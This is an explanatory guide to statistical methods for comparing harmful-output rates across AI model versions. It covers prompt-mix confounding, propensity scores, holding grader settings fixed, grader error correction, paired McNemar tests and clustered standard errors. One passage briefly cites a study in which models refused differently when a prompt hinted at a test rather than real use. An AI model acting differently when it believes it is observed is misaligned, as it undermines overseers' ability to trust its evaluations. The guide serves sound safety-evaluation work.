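# Comparing harmful-output rates between AI model versions: blocked designs and propensity-score matching

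## Why different prompts can reverse a comparison between versions

The harmful-output rate of a language model is the share of its responses, on a stated set of prompts, that a fixed grader labels harmful. The grader may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Developers, and outside auditors who have access, track the rate from one version of a model to the next for harms such as harassment or help with violent crime. Subtracting one version's rate from the other's is misleading when the two versions have answered different prompts, because some prompts draw harmful responses far more often than others, whichever version receives them. Most methods for correcting this come from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers have long had to compare groups of people who differed from the start.

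Suppose a developer has 10,000 responses from an old version and 10,000 from a new one, and sorts the prompts that produced them into two kinds.

| Kind of prompt | Old version: prompts | Harmful | Rate | New version: prompts | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 9 | 0.10% | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Risky | 1,000 | 50 | 5.00% | 4,000 | 160 | 4.00% |
| All | 10,000 | 59 | 0.59% | 10,000 | 163 | 1.63% |

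The new version's harmful-output rate is half the old version's on ordinary prompts and a fifth lower on risky prompts, but nearly three times as high overall. A manager who saw only the overall rates in the bottom row would hold back the safer version.

Each overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by the proportion of each kind of prompt. Risky prompts made up 10% of the old version's prompts and 40% of the new version's. A risky prompt is 50 times as likely as an ordinary one to draw a harmful response from the old version, and 80 times as likely with the new. On the same kind of prompt, the two versions' rates differ by a factor of two at most, so the mix of prompts affects the overall rates much more than the version does.

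The rise of 1.04 percentage points combines two changes. If the old version had answered the new version's mix of prompts, its rate would have risen from 0.59% to 2.06%, entirely because of the prompts. Replacing it with the new version on that same mix lowers the rate to 1.63%. A smaller difference in prompt mix could also reverse the comparison. At these rates, if risky prompts make up 10% of what the old version answers, the new version has a higher overall rate once they make up about 14% of what it answers.

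Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects half a century earlier. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, explain that it arises when the analyst overlooks a variable that is unevenly distributed between the groups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give a stylised table of university admissions with the same pattern as the one above. Women have the higher admission rate in both faculties (97% against 91% in one, 33% against 20% in the other) but the lower rate overall (78% against 84%), because more of them applied to the faculty that rejects most applicants.

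A pooled rate can also mislead in a milder way, by hiding a problem in some contexts. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compared models before and after training to reduce one kind of bias. The pooled results showed no worsening of other kinds, but splitting them by context showed that biases about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts. This is not a reversal caused by mismatched prompts, but it is another reason to check the results for each context as well as the pooled rate.

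### How prompt mixes come to differ

Sometimes the developer sends different prompts to different models on purpose. Many services use a router, software that picks which model answers each prompt. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a router sends harder queries to a larger model, a naive reading of the logs can make the larger model look worse.

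Safety routing also sorts conversations by risk. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan in September 2025 to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, the router was doing this, and the company was moving some of those conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead. In logs from these models, the most sensitive conversations would be concentrated in one model, and which model that was would depend on the month.

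Users also choose which model they use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of coding assistants, where a project's difficulty can affect both which assistant a developer picks and whether the assistant's code works. Raw comparisons of such logs are therefore between self-selected groups of users.

Even when neither a router nor the user chooses the model, prompts can change in the time between versions. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured such changes in WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI models, using data from April 2023 to May 2024. The study divided the prompts by period, type of user (early or late adopter, light or heavy use) and region. It then compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1 on which lower means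 more different. Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from a later period scored 0.54 on average against earlier ones, and the score fell as the time lag grew. Prompts from different user groups scored 0.61, and those from different regions scored 0.05.

The regional figure probably overstates how much prompts differ between regions. The study filtered for English prompts, but its example from Paris is in French, so some of the gap may come from language differences that the filter missed. MAUVE also measures any change in the prompts, harmless or not, so we cannot tell from a score of 0.54 whether the share of risky prompts rose, fell or stayed the same.

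Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured something closer to a prompt mix, labelling the purpose of about 175,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Looking up simple facts fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while generating text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, while individual users hardly changed their habits. Spring and autumn logs from the same product therefore come partly from different people. The same study found that WildChat is heavily skewed towards expert users and automated requests, so Seegmiller and Preum's exact figures may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

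The best evidence on harm itself comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across releases in the GPT-5 series. In the median category, the rate varied more during one version's time in service than it changed between one version and the next. In the categories that moved most, the change between versions was larger. OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during those months, so users' prompts can't explain all the variation within a version. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about raw differences between versions. Harassment, for instance, rose from 56.0 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2, measured in December and January, to 63.4 with GPT-5.4, measured in March. Those two rates alone can't show whether GPT-5.4 was a worse model or was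 measured over two weeks with different users.

### The quantity to estimate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* separates the mathematics of the reversal from its role in causal inference. The table's arithmetic is correct, but which row to act on is a causal question, because the developer wants to know what difference the version makes.

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each option, including the option nobody took. Each prompt x has two of them. Let O(x) be the probability that the old version's response to x is harmful, and N(x) the same probability for the new version. They are probabilities because a language model samples its words partly at random and can answer one prompt safely on Monday and harmfully on Tuesday. The effect of the new version on that prompt is N(x) − O(x). The overall effect is the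 average of these differences:

effect = Σ w(x) · [N(x) − O(x)]

Here w(x) is the weight of each prompt, and the weights add up to one. They describe the target mix, which is the mix of prompts for which the developer wants to state the difference. A log shows one response from one version for each prompt, so every difference is missing one of its two terms. Subtracting the raw rates fails because it averages N over one set of prompts and O over another.

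Someone has to choose the target mix of prompts, because the data don't determine it. In the worked table, the new version produces 5 fewer harmful responses than the old one per 10,000 ordinary prompts and 100 fewer per 10,000 risky prompts. If the share of risky prompts in the target mix is p, the new version produces 5 + 95p fewer harmful responses per 10,000 prompts overall.

With the old version's prompt mix (p = 0.1), the new version reduces harmful outputs by 14.5 per 10,000. This is the reduction that would have occurred if the new version had answered the old version's prompts, so it is useful to a developer reviewing a past period of service. With the new version's mix (p = 0.4), the reduction is 43 per 10,000, which is the harm avoided for people who actually used the new version. Today's traffic may match neither mix. If 20% of current prompts are risky, the reduction is 24 per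 10,000, and this is the figure to use for a decision about next month. Each figure is correct for its own question, but the largest is about three times the smallest, so readers can't interpret a reported difference unless the report names its target mix.

In this example, the new version has a lower overall harmful-output rate under any mix of prompts because it is better on both kinds. If each version were better on one kind, the target mix would determine which was safer overall. Suppose the new version's rate on risky prompts were 5.2%, slightly worse than the old version's 5%, with everything else the same. The two versions would then have equal overall rates when 20% of prompts are risky. The new version would be safer below that share and less safe above it.

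In published comparisons of capability, the mix of prompts sometimes affects rankings a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) broke down the results of a model leaderboard by category of prompt. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. By contrast, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, in three different ways. The gap between the two leading models was 9.8, 10.7 and 10.5 percentage points, and their order never changed. An analyst can tell how much the mix matters by looking at the results for each kind of prompt.

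### The terms, with one prompt as the example

A covariate is a property of the prompt or its user that was fixed before the model answered. If a user in Brazil asks in Portuguese which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, the covariates include the language, the topic, the user's country, and perhaps a risk score from a separate classifier. The length of the response and the user's next message are not covariates, because the model version influences both. Sorting prompts by either one could hide part of the effect that the developer wants to measure.

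A block is a group of prompts that are alike on chosen covariates, and the analyst compares the versions within each block. The Brazilian prompt, for example, might share a block with all other Portuguese questions about household chemicals. The worked table has two blocks, ordinary and risky. Averaging each version's block rates, weighted by each block's share of the same target mix, is called standardisation.

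Balance means that the covariates have similar distributions in the two sets of prompts after matching or weighting. If Portuguese questions about chemicals make up 2% of both sets, the sets are balanced in that respect. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide for medical researchers, advises examining how the groups differ in their mix before starting the main analysis.

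Overlap means that every kind of prompt in the target mix could have reached either version. If a router sent every question about poisonous gas to the new version, the logs would have no data on how the old version handles those questions, and weighting could not replace the missing data. Medical statisticians call overlap "positivity". *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* defines it as a probability of treatment strictly between 0 and 1 for everybody.

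A logged prompt's propensity score is the probability, given its covariates, that it went to the new version rather than the old. In the worked table, the new version answered 4,000 of the 5,000 risky prompts, so their score is 0.8. It answered 6,000 of the 15,000 ordinary prompts, so theirs is 0.4. The score adds nothing when there are only two kinds of prompt, but it helps when there are forty covariates, because hardly any two prompts agree on all of them and one number is much easier to match on. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin justified this method, and *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* restates their result for patients. Applied to logs, the result is that among prompts with the same true propensity score, those that went to the old version and those that went to the new have similar distributions of the measured covariates.

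A comparison based on logs also requires that there be no unmeasured differences. Among prompts with the same recorded covariates, which version answered must be unrelated to how readily the prompt draws a harmful response. Perhaps the Brazilian user had spent an hour trying to talk the old version into something dangerous, then gave up and switched to the new one. If the log doesn't record that, the prompt looks like any other question about cleaning products. A bigger log would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

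### Why a prompt is easier than a patient

Medical researchers have to rely on that assumption. In a well-known study of kidney stones, open surgery succeeded more often than closed procedures on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%). Yet it succeeded less often overall (78% against 83%), because doctors tended to give open surgery to patients with large stones. Nobody could treat the same patients again with the other procedure. As *A Resampling Approach for Causal Inference on Novel Two-Point Time-Series* explains, one person cannot be both treated and untreated, so researchers work with two populations and try to make them comparable.

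A developer can usually run the same prompt twice, because the text does not change and the model retains nothing from the first run if the service's memory features are off. Jin and Syrgkanis note that a developer can often store the prompt, the retrieved documents and the records of tool use, which leaves the model's sampling as the remaining source of chance. The developer can even run one prompt a hundred times on each version to estimate O(x) and N(x) for that prompt alone, whereas a doctor cannot do the same with two treatments for one patient.

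Running the same prompts through both versions has limits. In a long conversation, the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies, so Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their argument to single exchanges. If the model searches the web or edits files, those pages or files may have changed between runs. Companies also retire old versions, which may then be unavailable for testing.

The choice of method therefore depends on which versions can still be run. If both can, the developer uses a paired design, giving them exactly the same prompts. This makes propensity scores unnecessary because the prompt mixes are identical, but the developer must still pick prompts that represent the target mix.

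If a developer can run only one version but has logged conversations with the other, it can use replay, which means regenerating the next response in each logged conversation with the version it can run. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method for models awaiting release. The result applies to the logged version's prompt mix, so the developer has to reweight it if the target is a different mix.

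The comparison is hardest when only logs survive. An outside auditor may have conversations from two versions, one of which the provider has since switched off, and be unable to prompt either model. The auditor can then use propensity scores to match or weight the conversations, but the result depends fully on the assumptions that the two logs contain comparable prompts and that no unmeasured differences between them affect the rate of harmful output.

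## Scoring both versions with the same grader and the same settings

Matching the prompts makes a comparison fair only if the same grader scores both sets of responses and both versions run under the same settings. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, reports a test in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labelled the same 190 responses using the same instructions. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as complying with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. An analyst who graded an old version with GPT-4o and a new one with GPT-5.2 could therefore report that harmful output had fallen by more than half, even if the two versions behaved identically. Matching wouldn't catch this mistake, because the prompts would be the same.

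### What to hold fixed

| Hold fixed | How a change can look like a change in the model |
|---|---|
| Grader model and version | A more lenient grader lowers the rate for identical responses. |
| Grader prompt and cutoff | New wording or a higher cutoff reclassifies borderline responses. |
| Harm definition | Adding copyright infringement to the policy raises the rate of whichever version the developer grades afterwards. |
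| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | A new line about refusing medical questions lowers the rate without any retraining. |
| Sampling temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) | A harmful response that appears once in fifty tries at a normal temperature may never appear at zero. |
| Reasoning setting | A model may refuse after thinking a request through and comply when it answers at once. |
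| Safety filters | A filter that blocks harmful responses before they reach the log makes the version behind it look safer. |
| Serving configuration (software, hardware and the grouping of requests) | Tiny numerical differences can tip a borderline prompt from refusal to compliance. |

A developer may instead want to know whether the whole product became safer. Each version should then run with the system prompt and filters it ships with, and the developer shouldn't credit the result to the model's training. For either question, both versions need the same grader, grader prompt and harm definition.

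### How far the grader moves the rate

The wording of the grader's prompt can affect the measured harmful-output rate more than most differences between versions do. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then graded all the responses under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Some prompts used a different method, such as assessing each claim separately, but rewording accounted for most of the spread. Among prompts with the same method and framing, DeepSeek's rate still varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

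The effect varied across models and request types. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Rates moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests, 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and not at all for harassment requests. The 4.3-point change is large relative to that category's average rate of 5.5%. Rewording also changed which of two models looked safer. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which prompt was right. Repeating the comparison with several wordings is worthwhile if two versions are close.

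Graders disagree most about the responses that determine the harmful-output rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight graders scored the same 1,040 responses and produced rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them harmless. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that people had labelled harmful. The cutoff also affected the rate. On one grader's five-point scale, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when the cutoff rose from 3 to the top score.

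A newer grader may be more lenient than the old one, and adjusting its scores may not correct for the difference. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, and GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score while still writing a different rationale for each. Gemma became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no constant adjustment could have corrected its scores. The sizes of these shifts may not carry over from grading proposals to grading harm, but the shifts are a good reason to regrade old responses rather than adjust their scores.

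Scores from Perspective, an older commercial toxicity classifier, also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore a well-known set of prompts that it had first scored before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored stored outputs from 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same outputs. They recommended rescoring every text in a comparison with one version of the classifier.

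### How settings move the rate

A model's reasoning setting can affect its harmful-output rate more than a new version does. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful. With the same weights, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. A developer who tested the old version in one mode and the new version in the other would learn almost nothing about how the versions differ.

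Batching has a much smaller effect. To save money, a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the sums very slightly because of rounding. If two next words are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the response. *Detent* (2026) calls a system batch-invariant when a request gets the same output whatever else is in its batch.

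Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how batch conditions affect refusals. Changing them flipped 0.51% of safety labels in three small models. A reviewer read 63 of the candidate cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were grading errors, such as reworded refusals that the automatic scorer no longer recognised. After this review, the estimated rate fell to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and twice as many responses flipped towards refusal as towards compliance.

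A follow-up test suggests that batching itself causes the flips. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had flipped before, and 22 flipped again on the standard server software but none in its batch-invariant mode. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that companies mostly keep that mode for debugging, perhaps because it slows the server down. An effect of 0.16% hardly matters in a test with a harmful-output rate of 5%. It could matter when the two versions differ by a few responses in 10,000, although flips in opposite directions partly cancel.

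### How grading errors distort a rare harm

Even a grader that never changes makes mistakes. Let p be the true share of harmful responses. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. Then

measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

where s·p is the harm the grader catches and f·(1 − p) is the false alarms. Take the ordinary prompts from the earlier worked table, and treat 0.10% and 0.05% as the true rates of the old and new versions. Suppose each version answers a million such prompts and the grader catches 90% of harmful responses.

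| Version and false-positive rate | Truly harmful | Caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, f = 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% |
| New, f = 1% | 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 1.04% |
| New, f = 1.2% | 500 | 450 | 11,994 | 1.24% |

If the grader has a false-positive rate of 1% on both versions, over nine in ten flagged responses are harmless, and a true halving of harm appears as a 4% fall in the flagged rate. The distortion grows as the harm gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that false alarms inflate the measured rate in proportion to f/p, the false-positive rate divided by the true rate of harm, while missed cases lower it by the same proportion however rare the harm is.

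A false-positive rate of 1% would be good by published standards. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports rates between 10% and 22% for four safety classifiers on 100 responses from adversarial tests. Everyday traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because most of it looks nothing like a harmful exchange. But the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09% for even half of the old version's flagged responses to be harmful.

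If s and f are the same for both versions, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true one. In the example, it has the right sign but is 0.0445 percentage points instead of 0.05. Kaplan argues that a grader's blind spots and biases cancel in a comparison if they stay the same before and after the change. That is roughly true of the difference in rates when the grader is good, but not of the ratio, which is what people usually quote when they say harm has halved.

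Errors that differ between versions are more dangerous, because they can reverse the result. In the table's bottom row, the false-positive rate is 1.2% for the new version, which makes it look 14% worse even though it is safer. A rise from 1% to just under 1.05% would have hidden the improvement completely.

Such differences can arise from style alone. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same responses in other styles, and a human annotator gave almost exactly the same labels as before. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. Suppose the old and new versions both produce harmful responses to 5% of risky prompts, but the new one tends to write in a narrative style. At those miss rates, and ignoring false alarms, the measured rates would be 4.4% for the old version and 3.2% for the new.

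Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in the grading of exam answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because they judged Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's.

The standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, solves the formula for p:

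p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction needs separate values of s and f for each version unless the analyst can show they are equal. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the correction made the biology error worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The correction is also imprecise when harm is rare. If people check 1,000 harmless responses and the grader has flagged 10 of them, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected rate for the old version could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.7%, a range far too wide to compare two versions that differ by 0.05 points.

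### A procedure for grading

The developer should keep every response along with its label, and regrade all the old version's responses with the current grader in the same run as the new version's. Before grading, the developer should mix the two sets in random order and remove version names, dates and any sentence in which the model names itself. This keeps the grader, whether human or automated, from favouring the version it expects to be safer, though differences in style may still reveal which version wrote a response.

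People should then label a sample of flagged responses from each version, without knowing which version produced them. A plain random sample would waste most of their time, since 1,000 ordinary responses from the old version would contain about one harmful one. In the example, 1,000 flagged responses would contain about 83 harmful ones for the old version and 43 for the new. Multiplying each share by that version's measured rate gives 0.09% and 0.045%, so the halving is visible again. This works even if the false-positive rate differs between versions, because the reviewers remove the false positives.

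To find harm that the grader missed, people have to read some unflagged responses from each version, sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the cutoff and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This check matters most when the grader finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that a near-zero rate from a grader with low sensitivity is very weak evidence about the true rate.

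Before comparing the versions, the developer should run a null test, which compares one version with itself. Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice and analysed the two sets of answers as if they came from different models, so the true difference was zero. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources for itself, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. If a developer's intervals exclude zero much more often than one time in twenty, either the intervals are too narrow or something differs between the two runs.

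The two runs of the null test should differ in the same ways as the two runs of the real comparison. If the old and new versions will run on different servers, the two halves of the null test should too, because Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another. Repeated sampling reduces random noise but doesn't remove a difference between servers. A null test also can't detect grading errors that depend on a version's style, because both halves have the same style, so only the human labels can reveal those errors.

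For monitoring over months, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) recommends having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled responses. The responses never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. In a test where a newer Gemini model silently replaced the grader, this method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. The common alternative, repeating a significance test each time a new score arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

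## Running both versions on the same prompts

A developer who can still run both versions should use a paired design, running both on the same sample of prompts from the target mix with the same settings and grader. Differences between prompts then can't bias the comparison, even on properties that nobody recorded. Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, so a paired test often needs only a half or a third as many prompts as a test that gives each version its own set.

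### Why only discordant prompts matter

Suppose each version answers the same 10,000 prompts once.

| | New version harmful | New version harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 35 | 24 | 59 |
| Old version harmless | 10 | 9,931 | 9,941 |
| Total | 45 | 9,955 | 10,000 |

The old version's harmful-output rate is 0.59% and the new version's is 0.45%, a difference of 0.14 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain this difference, the analyst needs its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another.

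Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and let d be the new version's score minus the old version's. Then d is −1 for the 24 prompts that were harmful under the old version only, +1 for the 10 that were harmful under the new version only, and 0 for the other 9,966. Statisticians call the 34 prompts with different labels discordant. Write b for the 24, c for the 10 and n for the number of prompts. The average of d is (c − b)/n, which is the difference in rates. The square of d is 1 for discordant prompts and 0 for the rest, so its average is (b + c)/n. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and the standard error of a mean is the square root of the variance divided by n:

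paired standard error = √{ [ (b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)² ] / n }

The standard error here is 0.058 points, and the 95% interval for the new version's rate is 0.03 to 0.25 points below the old one's. The method is old, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) did much to bring it into language model testing.

The 35 prompts that were harmful under both versions don't appear in the formula. If there had been 350 of them, the difference and its standard error would be the same. This is why *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which compared models' refusals when a prompt hinted at a test and when it hinted at real use, drops prompts with the same label under both conditions from its significance test. Prompts with the same label under both versions still count towards n, which determines how large a change 14 fewer harmful responses is.

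An analyst who forgot that the prompts were the same would add the variances of the two rates and get a standard error of 0.102 points. The 95% interval would then include zero. The larger figure counts variation in how risky the prompts are as noise, even though both versions faced the same risky prompts. Pairing removes that shared variation:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance / n

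where the covariance measures how far the two versions' scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's (1947). If the versions are equally prone to harm, the harmful response to each discordant prompt is equally likely to come from either version, and the chance that 34 such prompts split 24 to 10 or more unevenly is 0.024. The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.17 for the same responses.

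The exact form of McNemar's test gives p-values that are slightly too large. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.017 here. The choice rarely matters, but the developer should make it before seeing the results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found one pair of models on a public leaderboard whose gap had a p-value of 0.049 by the standard approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. When harm is very rare, there may be too few discordant prompts for the exact test to reach the usual 5% threshold. Five that all fall the same way give a p-value of 0.06, so at least six are needed.

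### How often models fail on the same prompts

Pairing reduces the standard error only if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If the old version had failed on 24 prompts and the new one on 10 others, the paired and unpaired standard errors would both have been about 0.058 points.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail on the same prompts by giving 6,000 prompts to seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. About half the prompts were malicious, and 3.66% of the responses were harmful. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts. If the models had failed independently at that average rate, nearly 1,400 prompts would have drawn a harmful response, so the models shared far more failures than chance would produce. The overlap was still far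 from complete, since exactly one model failed on 159 prompts and all seven failed on only 18. On another 43, all three Gemma models failed and no others did, which suggests that successive versions of one model would share more failures than unrelated models do.

In 40 comparisons between models on knowledge and reasoning tests, Kotawala calculated that pairing always reduced the number of prompts needed, by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4 (median 2.15). The factor is roughly 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. In the worked example, r is 0.68, so the factor is about three.

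### Several responses per prompt

A discordant prompt doesn't prove that the versions differ on that prompt. If a prompt has a 50% chance of drawing a harmful output from each version, its two labels will differ half the time. Sixty-eight such prompts would produce 34 discordant ones on average, even with no difference between the versions.

Taking several responses from each version reduces this noise. Recall that O(x) and N(x) are the probabilities that the old and new versions respond harmfully to prompt x. If each version answers every prompt k times, and the analyst averages the scores for each prompt before comparing, then

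variance of the difference = (B + W/k) / n

B is the variance of N(x) − O(x) between prompts. W is the variance within prompts, the average of O(x)[1 − O(x)] + N(x)[1 − N(x)], which comes from randomness in the models' sampling of words. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the contribution from W.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed results from a large number of model pairs and found that W is usually the larger of the two variance components in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all concern correct answers, so W's share of the variance may be different for harm. If W made up three quarters of the variance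 in the worked example, ten responses per prompt would cut the standard error from 0.058 to 0.033 points.

New prompts would reduce the standard error further for the same number of responses. With a budget of R responses per version, n is R/k and the variance becomes (kB + W)/R, which is smallest when k is 1. Ten times as many prompts, each answered once, would bring the standard error down to 0.018 points. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in practice for single models' scores on MMLU. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the budget on more questions first. Repeats are worthwhile when the developer has run out of suitable prompts, as with a standard safety test of a few hundred requests.

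Testing each prompt with a single response gives an unbiased estimate of the harmful-output rate, because the prompts that happen to look worse than they are balance, on average, those that look better. Some safety researchers nonetheless call such tests unreliable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models, five times at each of four temperatures. At the highest temperature, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label between runs, though some of those changes were the grader's errors. For one model at that temperature, a single response matched the prompt's most common label only 90% of the time. These results are a good reason not to judge individual prompts from one response.

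Repeats do matter if the developer wants to know which prompts changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. Using one answer per question at temperature zero missed 42% of the changes found with ten answers, and a quarter of the changes it did find were not reliable. Temperature may explain part of this mismatch, since the ten answers used 0.7. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a single prompt's failure probability settle after about 20 to 50 responses.

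Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the noise, because doing so changes what the test measures. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always picks its more likely answer, and the average rises to 3/4.

### Templates, translations and paraphrases

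The standard error above assumes each prompt was drawn independently. Many safety tests break this assumption by wrapping a hundred requests in the same jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals) or by rewording one request five ways. If the new version refuses one paraphrase, it will probably refuse the others too, so five paraphrases provide less information than five unrelated requests.

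The remedy is to treat each family of related prompts as a cluster. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) · √[ Σ over clusters ( Σ within cluster (d − average d) )² ]

If a cluster's prompts vary independently, their deviations mostly cancel. If they all move together, the sum is large and so is the standard error. When clusters are of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

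design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × (correlation of d within clusters)

Suppose the 10,000 prompts in the example were 2,000 requests with five paraphrases each, and the correlation within clusters was 0.5. The design effect would be 3, so clustering would raise the standard error from 0.058 to 0.101 points, enough to cancel the whole benefit of pairing. The p-value would be about 0.17.

On real tests, the correction for clustering ranges from small to very large. Miller found that it raised the standard error of a single model's score by 10% on one reading test, nearly doubled it on a maths test with every question translated into several languages, and tripled it on another reading test. Comparing two models removes some of the shared difficulty, but not always enough to make the correction unnecessary. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, as clusters, the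 correlation within subjects was only 0.001 in the median comparison, but with about 860 questions per subject, that nearly doubled the variance. For one pair of models, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

Topics should count as clusters if the developer sampled them from many possible topics and wants to generalise to the others. If they are the complete list in the target mix, it is better to treat them as blocks with fixed weights. Paraphrases and translations of one request nearly always form a cluster.

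McNemar's test doesn't account for clusters, so the developer needs the clustered formula or a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data and recalculates the difference each time. The bootstrap must draw whole clusters. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), for example, compared six models on 600 prompts and drew each prompt together with all six responses.

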